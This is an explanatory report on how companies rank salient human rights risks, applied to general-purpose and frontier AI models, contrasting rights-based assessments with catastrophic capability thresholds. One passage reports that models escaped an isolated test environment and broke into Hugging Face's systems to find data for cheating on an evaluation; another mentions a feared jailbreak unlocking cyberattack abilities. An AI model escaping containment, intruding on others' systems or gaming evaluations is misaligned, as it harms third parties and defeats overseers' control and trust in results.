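# Identifying the Salient Human Rights Risks of General-Purpose and Frontier AI Models

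## How companies are expected to rank risks to human rights

A company's salient human rights issues are the human rights at risk of the most severe harm through its own activities or its business relationships. Companies identify these issues so that they can deal with the worst harms first. In an established industry, this work is fairly concrete. A mining company, for example, studies the villages that draw water near the pit, and a clothing brand studies the workers in its suppliers' factories. The work is much less concrete for the developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products, because most of those products do not exist when the developer finishes training.

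### The UN Guiding Principles

The expectation that companies rank harms this way comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, usually known as the UN Guiding Principles. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed them over six years as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The 31 principles, each with a short commentary, cover states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights (which includes the ranking of risks), and the remedies that should be available to victims.

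The UN Guiding Principles set a standard of expected conduct for companies of every size in every country, even where national law demands less. They are not binding law and, by their own terms, create no new obligations under international law. A company's legal liability for harming someone's rights still depends largely on national statutes and courts, but a company that falls short of the standard can lose investors, permits or recruits without having broken any law. Legislation overlaps with the standard in places. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, applied the same approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). That guidance is voluntary too, but it matches the ranking step to Articles 8 and 9 of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which also provide for companies to prioritise harms where necessary.

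Under Principle 12, the responsibility covers all internationally recognised human rights. At a minimum, these are the rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948, the two 1966 covenants that turned it into treaty law, and the core labour standards on trade unions, forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. They include the right to life and the ban on torture, as well as privacy, free expression, education, health and an adequate standard of living. Companies can also harm rights that look remote from business. The United Nations' interpretive guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), gives the example of the right to a fair trial, which a company can damage by obstructing evidence or interfering with witnesses. So a company cannot decide at the outset that its industry affects only a handful of rights. Nor can it offset harm to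 one right by supporting another, for example by paying for a school to make up for a polluted well.

### What makes a harm severe

Few companies can deal with every harm at once, so they need to rank harms by severity. The definition of severity is in the United Nations commentary to Principle 14, although that principle is mainly about how far a company's procedures may vary with its size. Under the commentary, companies should judge severity by the "scale, scope and irremediable character" of a harm.

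In the UN texts, "scale" means the gravity of a harm, or how serious it is for the person who suffers it. This can confuse new readers, because in ordinary English a large-scale harm is one that affects many people. The torture of a single prisoner is great in scale under the UN definition. Scope is the number of people the harm affects or could affect, including people it reaches only after a delay, as slow-acting pollution does. Remediability is how far those people can return to their earlier situation or to something equivalent. Money counts only to the extent that it can help them do so. No payment can restore a life, but back pay can more or less restore a worker whose employer withheld wages.

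Under the United Nations guide, a harm needs only one of these characteristics to count as severe, although graver and more widespread harms are often also harder to put right. The OECD gives an AI example of each characteristic. Its example of gravity is someone using an AI system to make explicit images of an individual for harassment and blackmail, which is severe even though it affects only one person. Its example of scope is biased recommendations in a government welfare system that lead to the cancellation of aid for thousands of families. Its example of harm that cannot be undone is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user.

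There is no formula for combining scale, scope and irremediability. A company judges the severity of each harm relative to the others it has found, and human rights law has no official hierarchy of rights to settle the comparison. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018) offers indicators: how far a harm cuts people off from basic necessities or freedoms such as education or a livelihood, what percentage of an identifiable group it affects, and whether those people can exercise the right again afterwards. These indicators help a company describe a harm, but they don't determine whether a grave harm to five people ranks above a milder one to five thousand. The company has to use its judgement and be ready to explain it.

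### The ranking, step by step

Ranking risks is one part of human rights due diligence, the ongoing process in which a company assesses harms to rights, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Statement of Salient Issues*, a guide for companies that report on human rights, briefly describes the ranking procedure.

The company begins by listing every human right that its activities or business relationships could harm. All the relevant departments contribute, and so should the people who might be harmed, known as rights-holders. They include the company's own staff and contract workers, workers at its suppliers, communities near its sites and users of its products. Past harms are a common guide to what may happen next, but the company should also include harms that could occur but have not yet done so.

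Next, the company ranks the entries by severity, and only then considers likelihood, the chance that a potential harm will occur. Ordinary risk management, by contrast, gives an event's probability about as much weight as its consequences. The United Nations guide rules out lowering the priority of a severe harm merely because it is unlikely, partly because a low probability does not make the harm easier to repair. In an OECD example, a power station may give priority to protecting lives in a natural disaster even though other harms are more likely. Likelihood can still help a company choose, for instance, between two harms of similar severity. But a company that follows the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework keeps severe but unlikely harms under consideration throughout.

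The OECD's newer guidance for AI seems to leave developers more discretion than the UN wording does. It treats the significance of a risk as a function of both severity and likelihood. If a system has one risk that is unlikely but very severe and another that is very likely but less severe, the OECD says the developer should consider and monitor both, and have processes ready for whichever it "considers most significant at that time".

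Finally, the company explains its conclusions to people inside and outside the business and asks what it has missed. Consultation can change the ranking, because people who wouldn't suffer a harm often misjudge how serious it is. The United Nations guide gives the example of damage to land that an indigenous community owns but does not farm. The company may see a minor loss of property that it can settle with money or a different plot, when the land may be central to the community's culture and beliefs. Similarly, a change in factory shifts that seems harmless to managers may seriously affect women with young children, or workers whose prayers the new hours interrupt. If a company cannot reach the people concerned, Principle 18 allows it to consult others instead, such as human rights defenders and independent experts.

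The ranking sets the order in which a company addresses harms, but the company remains accountable for all of them. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address everything at once should start with the most severe harms and with those that delay would make impossible to repair. The second condition can move a harm up the list. For example, a firm that has unfairly dismissed some workers can reinstate them fairly easily in the first weeks, but after a year they may have moved away to find other jobs. Once the company has dealt with the worst harms, it goes on to the next. Lesser harms can also become serious if nobody attends to them.

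Risk to people is different from risk to the business. A conventional corporate risk register records what could cost the company money, such as lawsuits, fines, lost customers and bad press. The United Nations commentary to Principle 17 allows companies to include human rights due diligence in the same system only if the system also covers risks to rights-holders. Shift, which helped to develop the Reporting Framework, contrasts salience with "materiality", the test by which companies choose what to put in their reports, in *What are salient human rights issues?* Materiality depends on the audience, since investors may care about different things from regulators, whereas salience depends on who stands to suffer most. The two lists often overlap because severe abuses tend to become expensive, but a harm to people with no lawyer and no access to the press might cost a company nothing and still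 belong at the top of its salience ranking. For the same reason, the United Nations guide rejects a simple cost-benefit analysis that weighs the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held to account for it.

### Causing, contributing and being linked to a harm

The ranking determines which risks a company should look at first. Under the UN Guiding Principles, what the company then owes the people affected depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it. The ordinary examples below come from the United Nations guide.

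A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers because of their race causes the harm itself. It has to stop and provide a remedy, such as an apology or compensation, to the people it has harmed.

Contribution usually involves a second party. Suppose a retailer changes a product's design at the last minute but insists on the original deadline and price, and the supplier breaks labour standards to deliver. The retailer has contributed to the harm because its demands helped push the supplier into mistreating its workers. The retailer must stop contributing to the harm and help remedy it. It must also use its leverage, meaning its power to change the supplier's behaviour, to reduce any remaining harm. The OECD adds that a contribution must be substantial, so trivial involvement does not count.

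A company can also be directly linked to a harm it did not cause or contribute to. The standard example is a retailer whose supplier, in breach of contract, passes embroidery work to children in their homes. The retailer may choose to provide a remedy but does not have to. It does have to use whatever leverage it has over the supplier, and if it has too little, it should try to get more, perhaps by offering training or working with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing how leaving would affect the people involved.

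A company that is at first only linked to a harm can later become a contributor to it. In a scenario from the OECD, a company builds an AI system to detect skin cancer and buys its training images from a firm whose workers label graphic pictures without mental health support. The buyer is at first only linked to the harm to those workers. If it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it.

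### An example from the clothing trade

Suppose a retailer buys shirts from a single factory with 1,200 workers. The retailer's staff visit the site, talk to workers and local unions, and draw up a short list of possible harms. The case is invented, but the UN and OECD texts use several of these harms as illustrations.

| Possible harm | Gravity | Scope | Remediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
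| Fire in a building with locked exits | Death or serious injury | Up to 1,200 workers | None for those who die | Low in any one year |
| Children embroidering at home for a subcontractor | High, with loss of schooling | About 40 children | Partial, since lost school years are hard to recover | High |
| Dismissal of workers who organise a union | Serious | A dozen workers directly; the others lose representation | Good at first, poor once they have moved away | Medium |
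| Unpaid overtime after late changes to orders | Moderate | Most of the workforce | Good, through back pay | Very high |

Ranking by severity puts the fire first, because it scores highest on all three characteristics, and unpaid overtime last. Ranking by likelihood alone would reverse those two positions. The order of the other harms is debatable. Someone could reasonably rank the dismissals above the child labour during the weeks when reinstatement is still possible, and workers on very low pay might object to the word "moderate" in the last row. The retailer talks to workers partly to hear such objections. These conversations may also reveal harms that nobody at head office thought of. For example, women on the late shift might say that the walk home after dark is dangerous, and the retailer would then add a row for it.

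The retailer can address the overtime right away, even though it ranks last. Its late orders contribute to that harm, so it can fix its ordering calendar and help with back pay while the slower work on fire safety continues. The ranking matters only where the company cannot address all the risks at once.

The retailer could find out what it needs to fill in every cell of the table. It knows the factory's address, roughly how many people work there and what they make, and it can send someone to check the doors.

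### Why a general-purpose model does not fit easily

According to the United Nations commentary to Principle 18, the purpose of an assessment is to understand the "specific impacts on specific people" in a specific context. The commentary describes four tasks in a typical assessment: studying the human rights situation before the activity starts, identifying who may be affected, listing the relevant rights, and projecting how the activity could harm those people. The developer of a general-purpose model can list the relevant rights, since they are the same for everyone. The other three tasks require a setting and a population, which for a general-purpose model depend largely on the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use in a particular place. When the model is released, many deployers have not yet decided what to build. This difficulty is no smaller for frontier models,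 the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, because a more capable model can serve more purposes.

Companies should start due diligence as early as possible and repeat it before major decisions such as a product launch. At that stage, a model's developer knows least about how the model will be used, which makes the risks even harder to rank.

In two OECD scenarios, whether a seller contributes to harm depends partly on what it knows about the buyer and the intended use. In both, a company sells an AI system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and messages. The first buyer is a warehouse operator with a reported record of fines for unlawful union-busting, and it uses the system to help identify and dismiss employees who it thinks are organising. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to lead to it, the product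 lacked adequate safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning. The second buyer is an academic institution that obtains the same system for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller does not contribute to that harm, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect abuse. A seller can distinguish between such cases only if its product has an intended use and it knows something about the buyer. The intended use of a general-purpose model may be little narrower than "tasks involving text".

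The UN Guiding Principles allow a company with a large, opaque network of thousands of suppliers to start with the areas where the risk is greatest, such as crops from a region known for child labour, instead of investigating every supplier. The OECD recommends the same approach for general-purpose AI, where a single firm may be linked to harms through hundreds or thousands of business relationships, and it asks firms to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. This helps to some degree, but a developer about to release a model has to rank uses that are still partly hypothetical, whereas a buyer of farm produce is ranking existing suppliers in places with a record it can look up. The OECD also warns that people can repurpose AI systems for harmful ends even when the design was innocuous.

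Before release, a developer can already identify the workers who label its data, many of the people whose personal information it collected for training, and the communities that share a water supply with its data centres. For these people, the ordinary procedure works about as well as it does for a mine or a clothing factory. The difficulty is limited to the people whom the finished model will affect through products that others build.

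Frontier developers also use a ranking method that depends less on knowing the people affected. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit in advance to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back. These thresholds usually concern catastrophic risks. Because they are based on what a model can do in tests, a developer can check them before anyone has built a product on the model.

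## The case for ranking a model's risks by harm to rights-holders

Supporters of the human rights approach think a developer should start from the people its model could hurt, much as a mining company or a clothing brand would. Capability thresholds start instead from what the model can do. The UN human rights office makes the case for the human rights approach through its B-Tech Project, which applies the UN Guiding Principles to digital technology. BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, also makes this case. Both have focused on generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video and mostly run on general-purpose models.

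BSR accepts that a developer cannot foresee every product others will build on its model, but argues that some rights are at risk in almost any use because generative AI systems share certain features. For example, any system that generates convincing text and pictures can make disinformation easier to produce, whoever deploys it.

### Why start from rights

States have already agreed on a list of human rights, so a developer that uses it does not have to invent its own. Many AI companies have instead adopted principles such as fairness, accountability and transparency. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) criticises these ethical frameworks as fragmented, because they rest on different ideas and people interpret them differently. Two companies can both promise fairness and mean different things by it, whereas treaties set out rights such as non-discrimination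 in text that outsiders can hold a company to. The B-Tech Project similarly argues, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, that rights give businesses, lawmakers and campaigners agreed norms and a shared language.

Governments have begun to apply that list to AI. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the resolution includes privacy, non-discrimination, free expression, participation in public affairs and decent labour standards among the rights at risk, and calls for human rights due diligence. It is harder to agree on what the list requires, however, and a council resolution does not bind companies.

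A rights assessment also looks at who suffers a harm. BSR pays particular attention to people whom laws, social customs or poverty already put at a disadvantage, and to people who may not speak up because they need to stay hidden, such as undocumented migrants. The same failure can affect people very differently. If a chatbot leaks a home address, most people will face some worry and inconvenience, but a dissident in an authoritarian state may be arrested. A test of the model alone would record the same leak in both cases. The assessment also covers people who never use the system. When a paralegal uses a chatbot to prepare court documents, the client bears the consequences of a mistake.

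Many of the harms this approach covers are already happening. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report of a UK parliamentary inquiry, describes people using AI to make sexualised fake images of women and girls, to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Some of this evidence has little to do with general-purpose models, since prisoner profiling, for example, usually runs on specialised software. In more relevant cases that BSR cites, some users have killed themselves after conversations with companion chatbots, and others have removed the safeguards from openly available image models such as Stable Diffusion to "undress" people or produce sexual images of children. None of these harms would count as a catastrophe under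 a definition that requires mass deaths or enormous financial damage.

Finally, the UN Guiding Principles cover what a company owes people after a harm has occurred. A capability threshold commits a developer to act before a disaster, but it does not help someone who has already lost money or privacy. BSR mentions a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about a discount. A tribunal found the airline liable for damages. That customer knew which company to pursue, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that gaps between the UK's many regulators will leave some victims of AI without redress, and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems.

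### The B-Tech list of ten rights

In 2024 the B-Tech Project published its *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, which covers ten human rights that generative AI may harm. The taxonomy supplements the project's main paper on generative AI (Lazzaro, 2024, *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*). BSR worked with B-Tech on both documents before publishing its own, longer assessment. The table below pairs each of the ten rights with an example from BSR's assessment.

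| Right in the B-Tech taxonomy | An example of a risk, from BSR |
|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | Criminals imitate the voice of a relative to lure someone to a place where they can rob or assault them |
| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | An image generator shows doctors and chief executives mostly as white men |
| Owning property | People with little technical knowledge lose money to AI-assisted scams |
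| Privacy | A chatbot reveals addresses and bank details that were in its training data |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | A mental health companion uses its memory of a patient's conversations to nudge them into buying medicines |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | A tax chatbot gives people the wrong filing dates |
| Taking part in public affairs | Faked recordings of opposition leaders reduce turnout at an election |
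| Work and earning a living | An insurance company installs a chatbot and hires fewer call centre workers |
| Rights of the child | Someone combines the faces of real children with nude bodies |
| Culture, art and science | An image generator imitates a living artist's style and takes some of the artist's income |

Some of these harms, such as fraud and propaganda, existed before generative AI and have become cheaper or more common. Others are new in kind. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, draws this distinction for AI in general. When software takes over something people already did, such as removing social media posts or tapping phones, it often differs in scope, speed and scale. He sees newer problems in the demand for training data, which is so large that it gives companies a strong incentive to breach privacy, and in mistakes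 that no human would make, such as operating on the wrong organ. It can also be very hard to identify a person responsible for what an algorithm did, especially when many firms were involved.

The B-Tech taxonomy does not rank the ten rights or the risks to them. A developer can use it to draw up the initial list that the UN Guiding Principles call for, but must then judge severity itself. B-Tech has since worked on more practical guidance. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) describes a B-Tech toolkit for bringing human rights into every stage of an AI system's life. It is meant to change how companies and regulators usually work, which is to consider rights only after a system is in use and people have gone to court.

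### BSR's assessment of the generative AI value chain

BSR's assessment, published in February 2025, is more selective than the taxonomy. It identifies the risks that BSR considers most salient and traces them to particular companies' decisions.

BSR has a commercial interest in this subject. Its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and it has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments in the technology sector. Employees of OpenAI and Google gave input on the 2025 assessment, as did staff of civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Because BSR helped produce the B-Tech taxonomy, the overlap between that taxonomy and BSR's own list is weak evidence that either is right.

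BSR combined desk research with interviews of researchers, civil society organisations and people across the industry. It also drew on its own confidential assessments of generative AI products from the previous two years. It identified risks by working from the main human rights treaties, including those on women, children, migrant workers and people with disabilities. The people it consulted were mostly academics, digital rights groups and specialists in responsible AI. They stood in for the people affected, who could number in the billions, and may have misjudged how serious some of the harms are.

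BSR divides the actors in generative AI into five kinds and illustrates them with an invented product. A data supplier sells recordings and other material to AI Lab X, a foundation model developer (BSR's term for a company that trains general-purpose models). SoftCo, a downstream developer, pays for access to the lab's model and builds an app that turns video meetings into notes. Z Corp, a pharmaceutical company, is the deployer. It buys the app for its employees, and those who use it are the individual users. One company can fill several of these roles. With ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies some of the data, trains the model, builds the application and offers it to the public.

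The assessment covers six categories of salient risk:

- **Equality and non-discrimination.** BSR found four risks here: outputs that encourage discrimination, misrepresentation of certain groups, bias in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, and poor performance for some groups of users. Its example of the last is a chatbot that makes many more errors in Palestinian Arabic than in other languages, so that people who ask it about health insurance or benefits get confusing answers and wait longer for help.
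- **Access to information.** A model can state falsehoods as fact, and people can use it to produce disinformation. BSR adds a third risk, which is that synthetic pictures and text become so common that people stop trusting accurate information.
- **Privacy.** Besides leaks of personal data and sexual images made without consent, BSR is concerned about analysis. In one scenario, an authoritarian government uses a generative AI tool to search security camera footage for the practices of a banned religious minority.
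- **Economic, social and cultural rights.** The risks are lost jobs, use of creative work without payment, and cyberattacks and scams that cost people their property.
- **Bodily integrity.** People can use generative AI to incite violence between religious groups or to help them attack an individual. Failures in critical systems come under this heading too, as when an AI interface misreads an operator's instruction and cuts off the electricity.
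- **Freedom of thought and opinion.** Users may come to rely on chatbots so heavily that they lose the habit of critical analysis. Companies may also use what a chatbot knows about someone to influence their behaviour.

Most of BSR's examples are hypothetical. They explain how a harm could happen, but not how often it does. BSR says others had already identified many or all of these risks, and that its own contribution was to express them in terms of human rights and connect them to what each company does.

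Its scenario about job applications illustrates those connections. A chatbot that screens CVs favours men over equally qualified women. The data supplier provided more CVs from qualified men than from qualified women and did not disclose the imbalance. The model's developer did not correct for bias, so the model came to favour names it associated with men. A downstream developer built the screening tool without testing it for bias and sold it to public bodies. The tool had a manual mode in which staff could read CVs with the names removed, but the public bodies did not train anyone to use it. Their recruiters accepted the chatbot's choices without checking them. Any one of these parties could have reduced the harm. If the model's developer looked only at its own model, it might notice the bias without knowing that public employers were relying on the model.

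### Who owes a remedy

The value chain makes it harder to decide who must compensate victims. BSR thinks deployers and users will most often cause a harm themselves, while data suppliers and the developers of general-purpose models will more often contribute to it or be directly linked to it. But the makers of an app designed to "undress" people in photographs cause harm even when customers use the app as intended, and suppliers who put protected creative work into a dataset directly harm the property rights of the work's owners.

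For most model developers, a duty of remedy depends on whether they contributed to the harm or were only linked to it. BSR puts weight on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took adequate precautions. A developer that releases a general-purpose image app with nothing to stop users from making nude pictures of real people has likely contributed to the harm. If the developer had carried out due diligence and installed effective safeguards, it might only be linked to the harm and would owe the victim no remedy.

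This gives companies a reason to take precautions, but it also means that the duty of remedy gives victims less than it may first seem to. A woman who finds fake nude pictures of herself online suffers the same harm whether or not the developer was careful. The user who made the pictures would still be responsible, but she may never find out who that was. When several companies do owe a remedy, BSR proposes that one of them act as a single point of contact, so that they cannot each refer the victim to the next.

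### Harms that occur before a model is released

Some people are harmed before a model reaches its users. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) examines these "upstream" harms. Its best-known example is OpenAI's use of workers in Kenya to process violent and psychologically harmful text for training ChatGPT. *Time* reported in 2023 that these workers earned less than $2 an hour. Meta, too, has used low-wage African workers to moderate content and process training data. Johnston also describes labour abuses in the mining of metals for advanced computer chips and the carbon emissions from training.

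Capability tests cannot detect any of this. Two models could get identical results on every test of dangerous abilities even if one developer paid its data workers well and gave them counselling while the other did neither. A rights assessment can distinguish between the two developers, in this case without predicting how anyone will use the model, because each developer can find out how many people label its data, what they are paid and what they have to read. A developer can repay lost wages but may not be able to undo psychological damage, which makes that damage the more severe harm under the UN definition.

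Johnston gives several reasons why these upstream harms still get less scrutiny than the effects of finished systems. Many users and policymakers do not know about them, AI companies seem to regard them as outside their ethical and legal responsibility, and new AI regulation tends to focus on how people use AI. Johnston does not think that focus is misplaced, because downstream harms are harder to regulate, whereas governments can adapt existing trade, labour and environmental laws to upstream ones. But many of the laws that require companies to check their supply chains for abuses cover physical goods more than services, so they may not apply to AI developers.

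BSR's assessment has a similar gap. It lists unsafe conditions and unfair pay for data labellers among the ways suppliers can create risk, but does not include them in its six categories of salient risks. It also leaves out the suppliers of hardware and data centres, although it acknowledges that they raise salient risks of their own. An assessment can start from human rights and still give little attention to the people who do the early work on a model.

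### What developers have published

It is difficult to find out how frontier developers rank the human rights risks of their own models because much of this work is confidential. BSR wrote in early 2025 that companies had published few human rights assessments of AI in full. One exception it mentioned was Microsoft's assessment of its enterprise cloud and AI business. That assessment covers a line of business, whereas a salience ranking for a model would need to address that model's particular abilities and likely uses.

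Later that year, Shany criticised some major AI companies for adopting only very general human rights policies, which do not explain in detail which rights apply to their AI products or how. Meta's corporate human rights policy and Google's AI principles were among the documents he cited. He added that these companies tend not to provide independent complaints bodies.

Both remarks are about the industry as a whole and are now at least a year old. They do not show which of Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic name salient human rights issues for individual models, or how those companies would choose them. The Global Network Initiative's *2026 Rights & Risks Forum Event Report* (2026) covers a two-day meeting in Dublin in April on how technology companies can assess risks to human rights. But an outsider cannot learn from a meeting about methods, or from a policy that commits a company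 to respecting all rights, whether the company thinks sexual deepfakes, say, are a worse problem than lost jobs.

Several frontier developers publish detailed documents about catastrophic risk, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### Domino and Weedon on who defines the risks

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to the influence of such documents. They argue that companies and commentators treat risk as an objective property of a model that experts can name, measure and contain, even though somebody first had to decide what to name and measure. Technical language makes those decisions look like neutral findings. The usual remedy is then another technical safeguard, which the developer and its evaluators are best placed to provide, and questions about rights or compensation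 receive less attention. Domino and Weedon accept that company taxonomies have practical uses, such as setting priorities and complying with regulation, but they think the taxonomies also shape what the public regards as a risk.

Domino and Weedon support this argument with two events from 2026. After Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the US government issued an export control directive that led the company to suspend access. Officials worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that could unlock cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon complain that the discussion was about capabilities and thresholds, although the government had acted without a clear process or standard of evidence.

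A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent and AI that was out of control. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but still found that several human decisions about the test's design and configuration had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was using the internet. Someone who heard only about a rogue agent might ask how to build a stronger test environment, but not who knew about the problem in May and what they did about it.

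Other researchers question how the field defines harm. In system safety, the engineering discipline that deals with dangerous machinery, harm has traditionally meant physical damage to people, property or the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to widen that definition for AI, particularly to cover the ways AI systems reinforce existing social harms.

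Domino and Weedon are right that a company's choice of tests reflects its judgement about what matters, but the results of those tests are not subjective. Whether a model can find its way into another company's network, for example, is a question of fact, which the Hugging Face incident settled. Domino and Weedon's argument also applies to their own side, because human rights and BSR's six categories reflect choices too. Governments, however, negotiated the human rights treaties in public, over many years and with no particular product to defend, whereas a company that writes its own list of risks is also deciding what it will have to answer for. That is a good reason to involve outsiders in defining a model's risks, but it does not show that the risks on the companies' lists are small.

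### Whether human rights law misses what is new about AI

Shany supports the human rights approach but concludes that existing rights protect many, but not all, of the basic needs and interests that AI affects. The rights to privacy and non-discrimination clearly apply, while others apply only in part. For example, the right to a fair hearing allows someone on trial to demand the reasons for a decision, but there is no general right to an explanation from an automated system. Freedom of thought offers some protection against manipulation by AI, but the law does not define manipulation or distinguish it from ordinary persuasion.

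The clearest gap concerns human contact. An automated system might reject a job applicant accurately and without bias, but never give the applicant a chance to speak to a person. Existing law guarantees human involvement in some legal proceedings and forbids degrading treatment, but neither protection covers this case, so a developer that listed only recognised rights might leave this harm out. Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights to fill such gaps. It would include a right to a human decision, along with protections on access to AI, privacy, bias, transparency, manipulation and accountability. He recommends starting with a non-binding text because a treaty is unlikely at present.

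Some of the people Shany consulted did not agree that a new bill was essential and preferred to let courts and scholars extend existing rights case by case. Many human rights advocates also fear that creating new rights will dilute the old ones, or that admitting a gap in the law will make it harder to rely on existing rights in the meantime. Shany replies that judges have had few opportunities to rule on AI, and that stretching old rights too far makes them vague and can provoke a political backlash.

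The problem is less serious for a company ranking risks than for a court. The UN Guiding Principles set recognised rights as the minimum, so a developer can add the rejected job applicant to its list without waiting for a treaty. But it can also leave the applicant out, and an outsider who objected would have no agreed text to cite. Resolution 63/15 may help a little, since it refers to explainability and meaningful human oversight. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

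### Whether a list of nearly every right can set priorities

A second objection is that a general-purpose model can affect almost any right, so the list of risks is too long to be useful. The B-Tech taxonomy covers ten rights without ranking them. BSR uses only six categories, but one of them includes work, property, health, education, culture and an adequate standard of living. BSR also warns that salient risks may fall outside all six.

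After listing the risks, a developer can rank them by severity. This works well when the risks differ greatly in severity, as in two of BSR's examples, sexual images of real children and a chatbot that gives taxpayers the wrong filing dates. The images do grave harm to each child, and once they have spread, nobody can fully withdraw them. A tax office can usually correct a late return and cancel the penalty. A developer can see that it should work on the images first, even if it doesn't know who will deploy its model.

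Human rights law also offers guidance when two rights conflict. A chatbot that answers chemistry questions freely helps students, but it may also help someone who wants to injure people. BSR's method for such cases comes from the established rules on when restricting a right is legitimate. The restriction must address a precise threat, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and not discriminate. A developer that followed these rules would not block all chemistry questions if a narrower filter on dangerous recipes would work as well.

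The middle of the list is harder to rank. It might contain the loss of call centre jobs, voice-cloning scams and a gradual decline in people's ability to think critically. BSR does not rank its six categories, and it found severity hard to determine for so broad a subject. A voice-cloning scam is graver for its victim than a slight decline in critical thinking, but far more people may suffer that decline, and it isn't clear how anyone would reverse it. A developer that can work on only one of these problems this year has to choose which one itself and defend the choice to the people affected by the others.

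## The case for thresholds on catastrophic capabilities

A developer can agree that an engineered epidemic would be worse than lost jobs or voice-cloning scams without deciding which of those two is worse. Supporters of capability thresholds start with a few harms as severe as such an epidemic, work out which abilities a model would need to bring one about, and test for those abilities before release. Anthropic has had such a policy since September 2023. OpenAI published its first version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

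### Why the safeguards have to come first

Most safety rules come from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the fault and airlines correct it in the rest of the fleet. This works when the damage from one accident is limited. Investigators could learn from an engineered epidemic too, but possibly only after millions of deaths. A ranking under the UN Guiding Principles would also put mass death at the top, however unlikely it was.

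A developer cannot always take back a release. Once somebody has copied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the developer can no longer change that copy or switch it off. Filters, monitoring and protection against theft take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof of harm will build them too late.

A developer can also run these tests before knowing who will build on the model. For example, it can test whether the model could help a science graduate make a known weapon. The result doesn't show whether anyone will try, but the developer gets it early enough to act.

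Thresholds may also help people agree on a policy even if they disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a joint report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Because a threshold is a conditional commitment, people who doubt that any model will reach it soon give up little by agreeing to it, while those who expect a model to reach it next year get a promise of action.

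### How a threshold works in the case of biological weapons

A developer first chooses a domain. All three companies have chosen chemical and biological weapons. A small group could kill a great many people with such a weapon. Most groups lack expert knowledge, among other things, and a model might supply it.

The developer then describes a path from the model to the harm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains two such paths. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make or obtain a known type of weapon. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs wants to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The team's main obstacle is that only a few hundred people in the world may have the expertise it needs.

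Each path has its own threshold. A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with that basic background. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can do the work of the missing specialist. For CB-2, Anthropic compares what a team can do with the model to what the same team could have done with the best AI of 2023.

Next the developer tests the model. Testers generally ask it expert questions, have specialists judge its plans, and sometimes compare how people perform with and without it. They have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because an attacker would too. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting a model attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer. A model may also refuse a task it can do, so developers sometimes test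 a version with less safety training.

Someone then has to judge whether the results meet the threshold. Developers report these judgements in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

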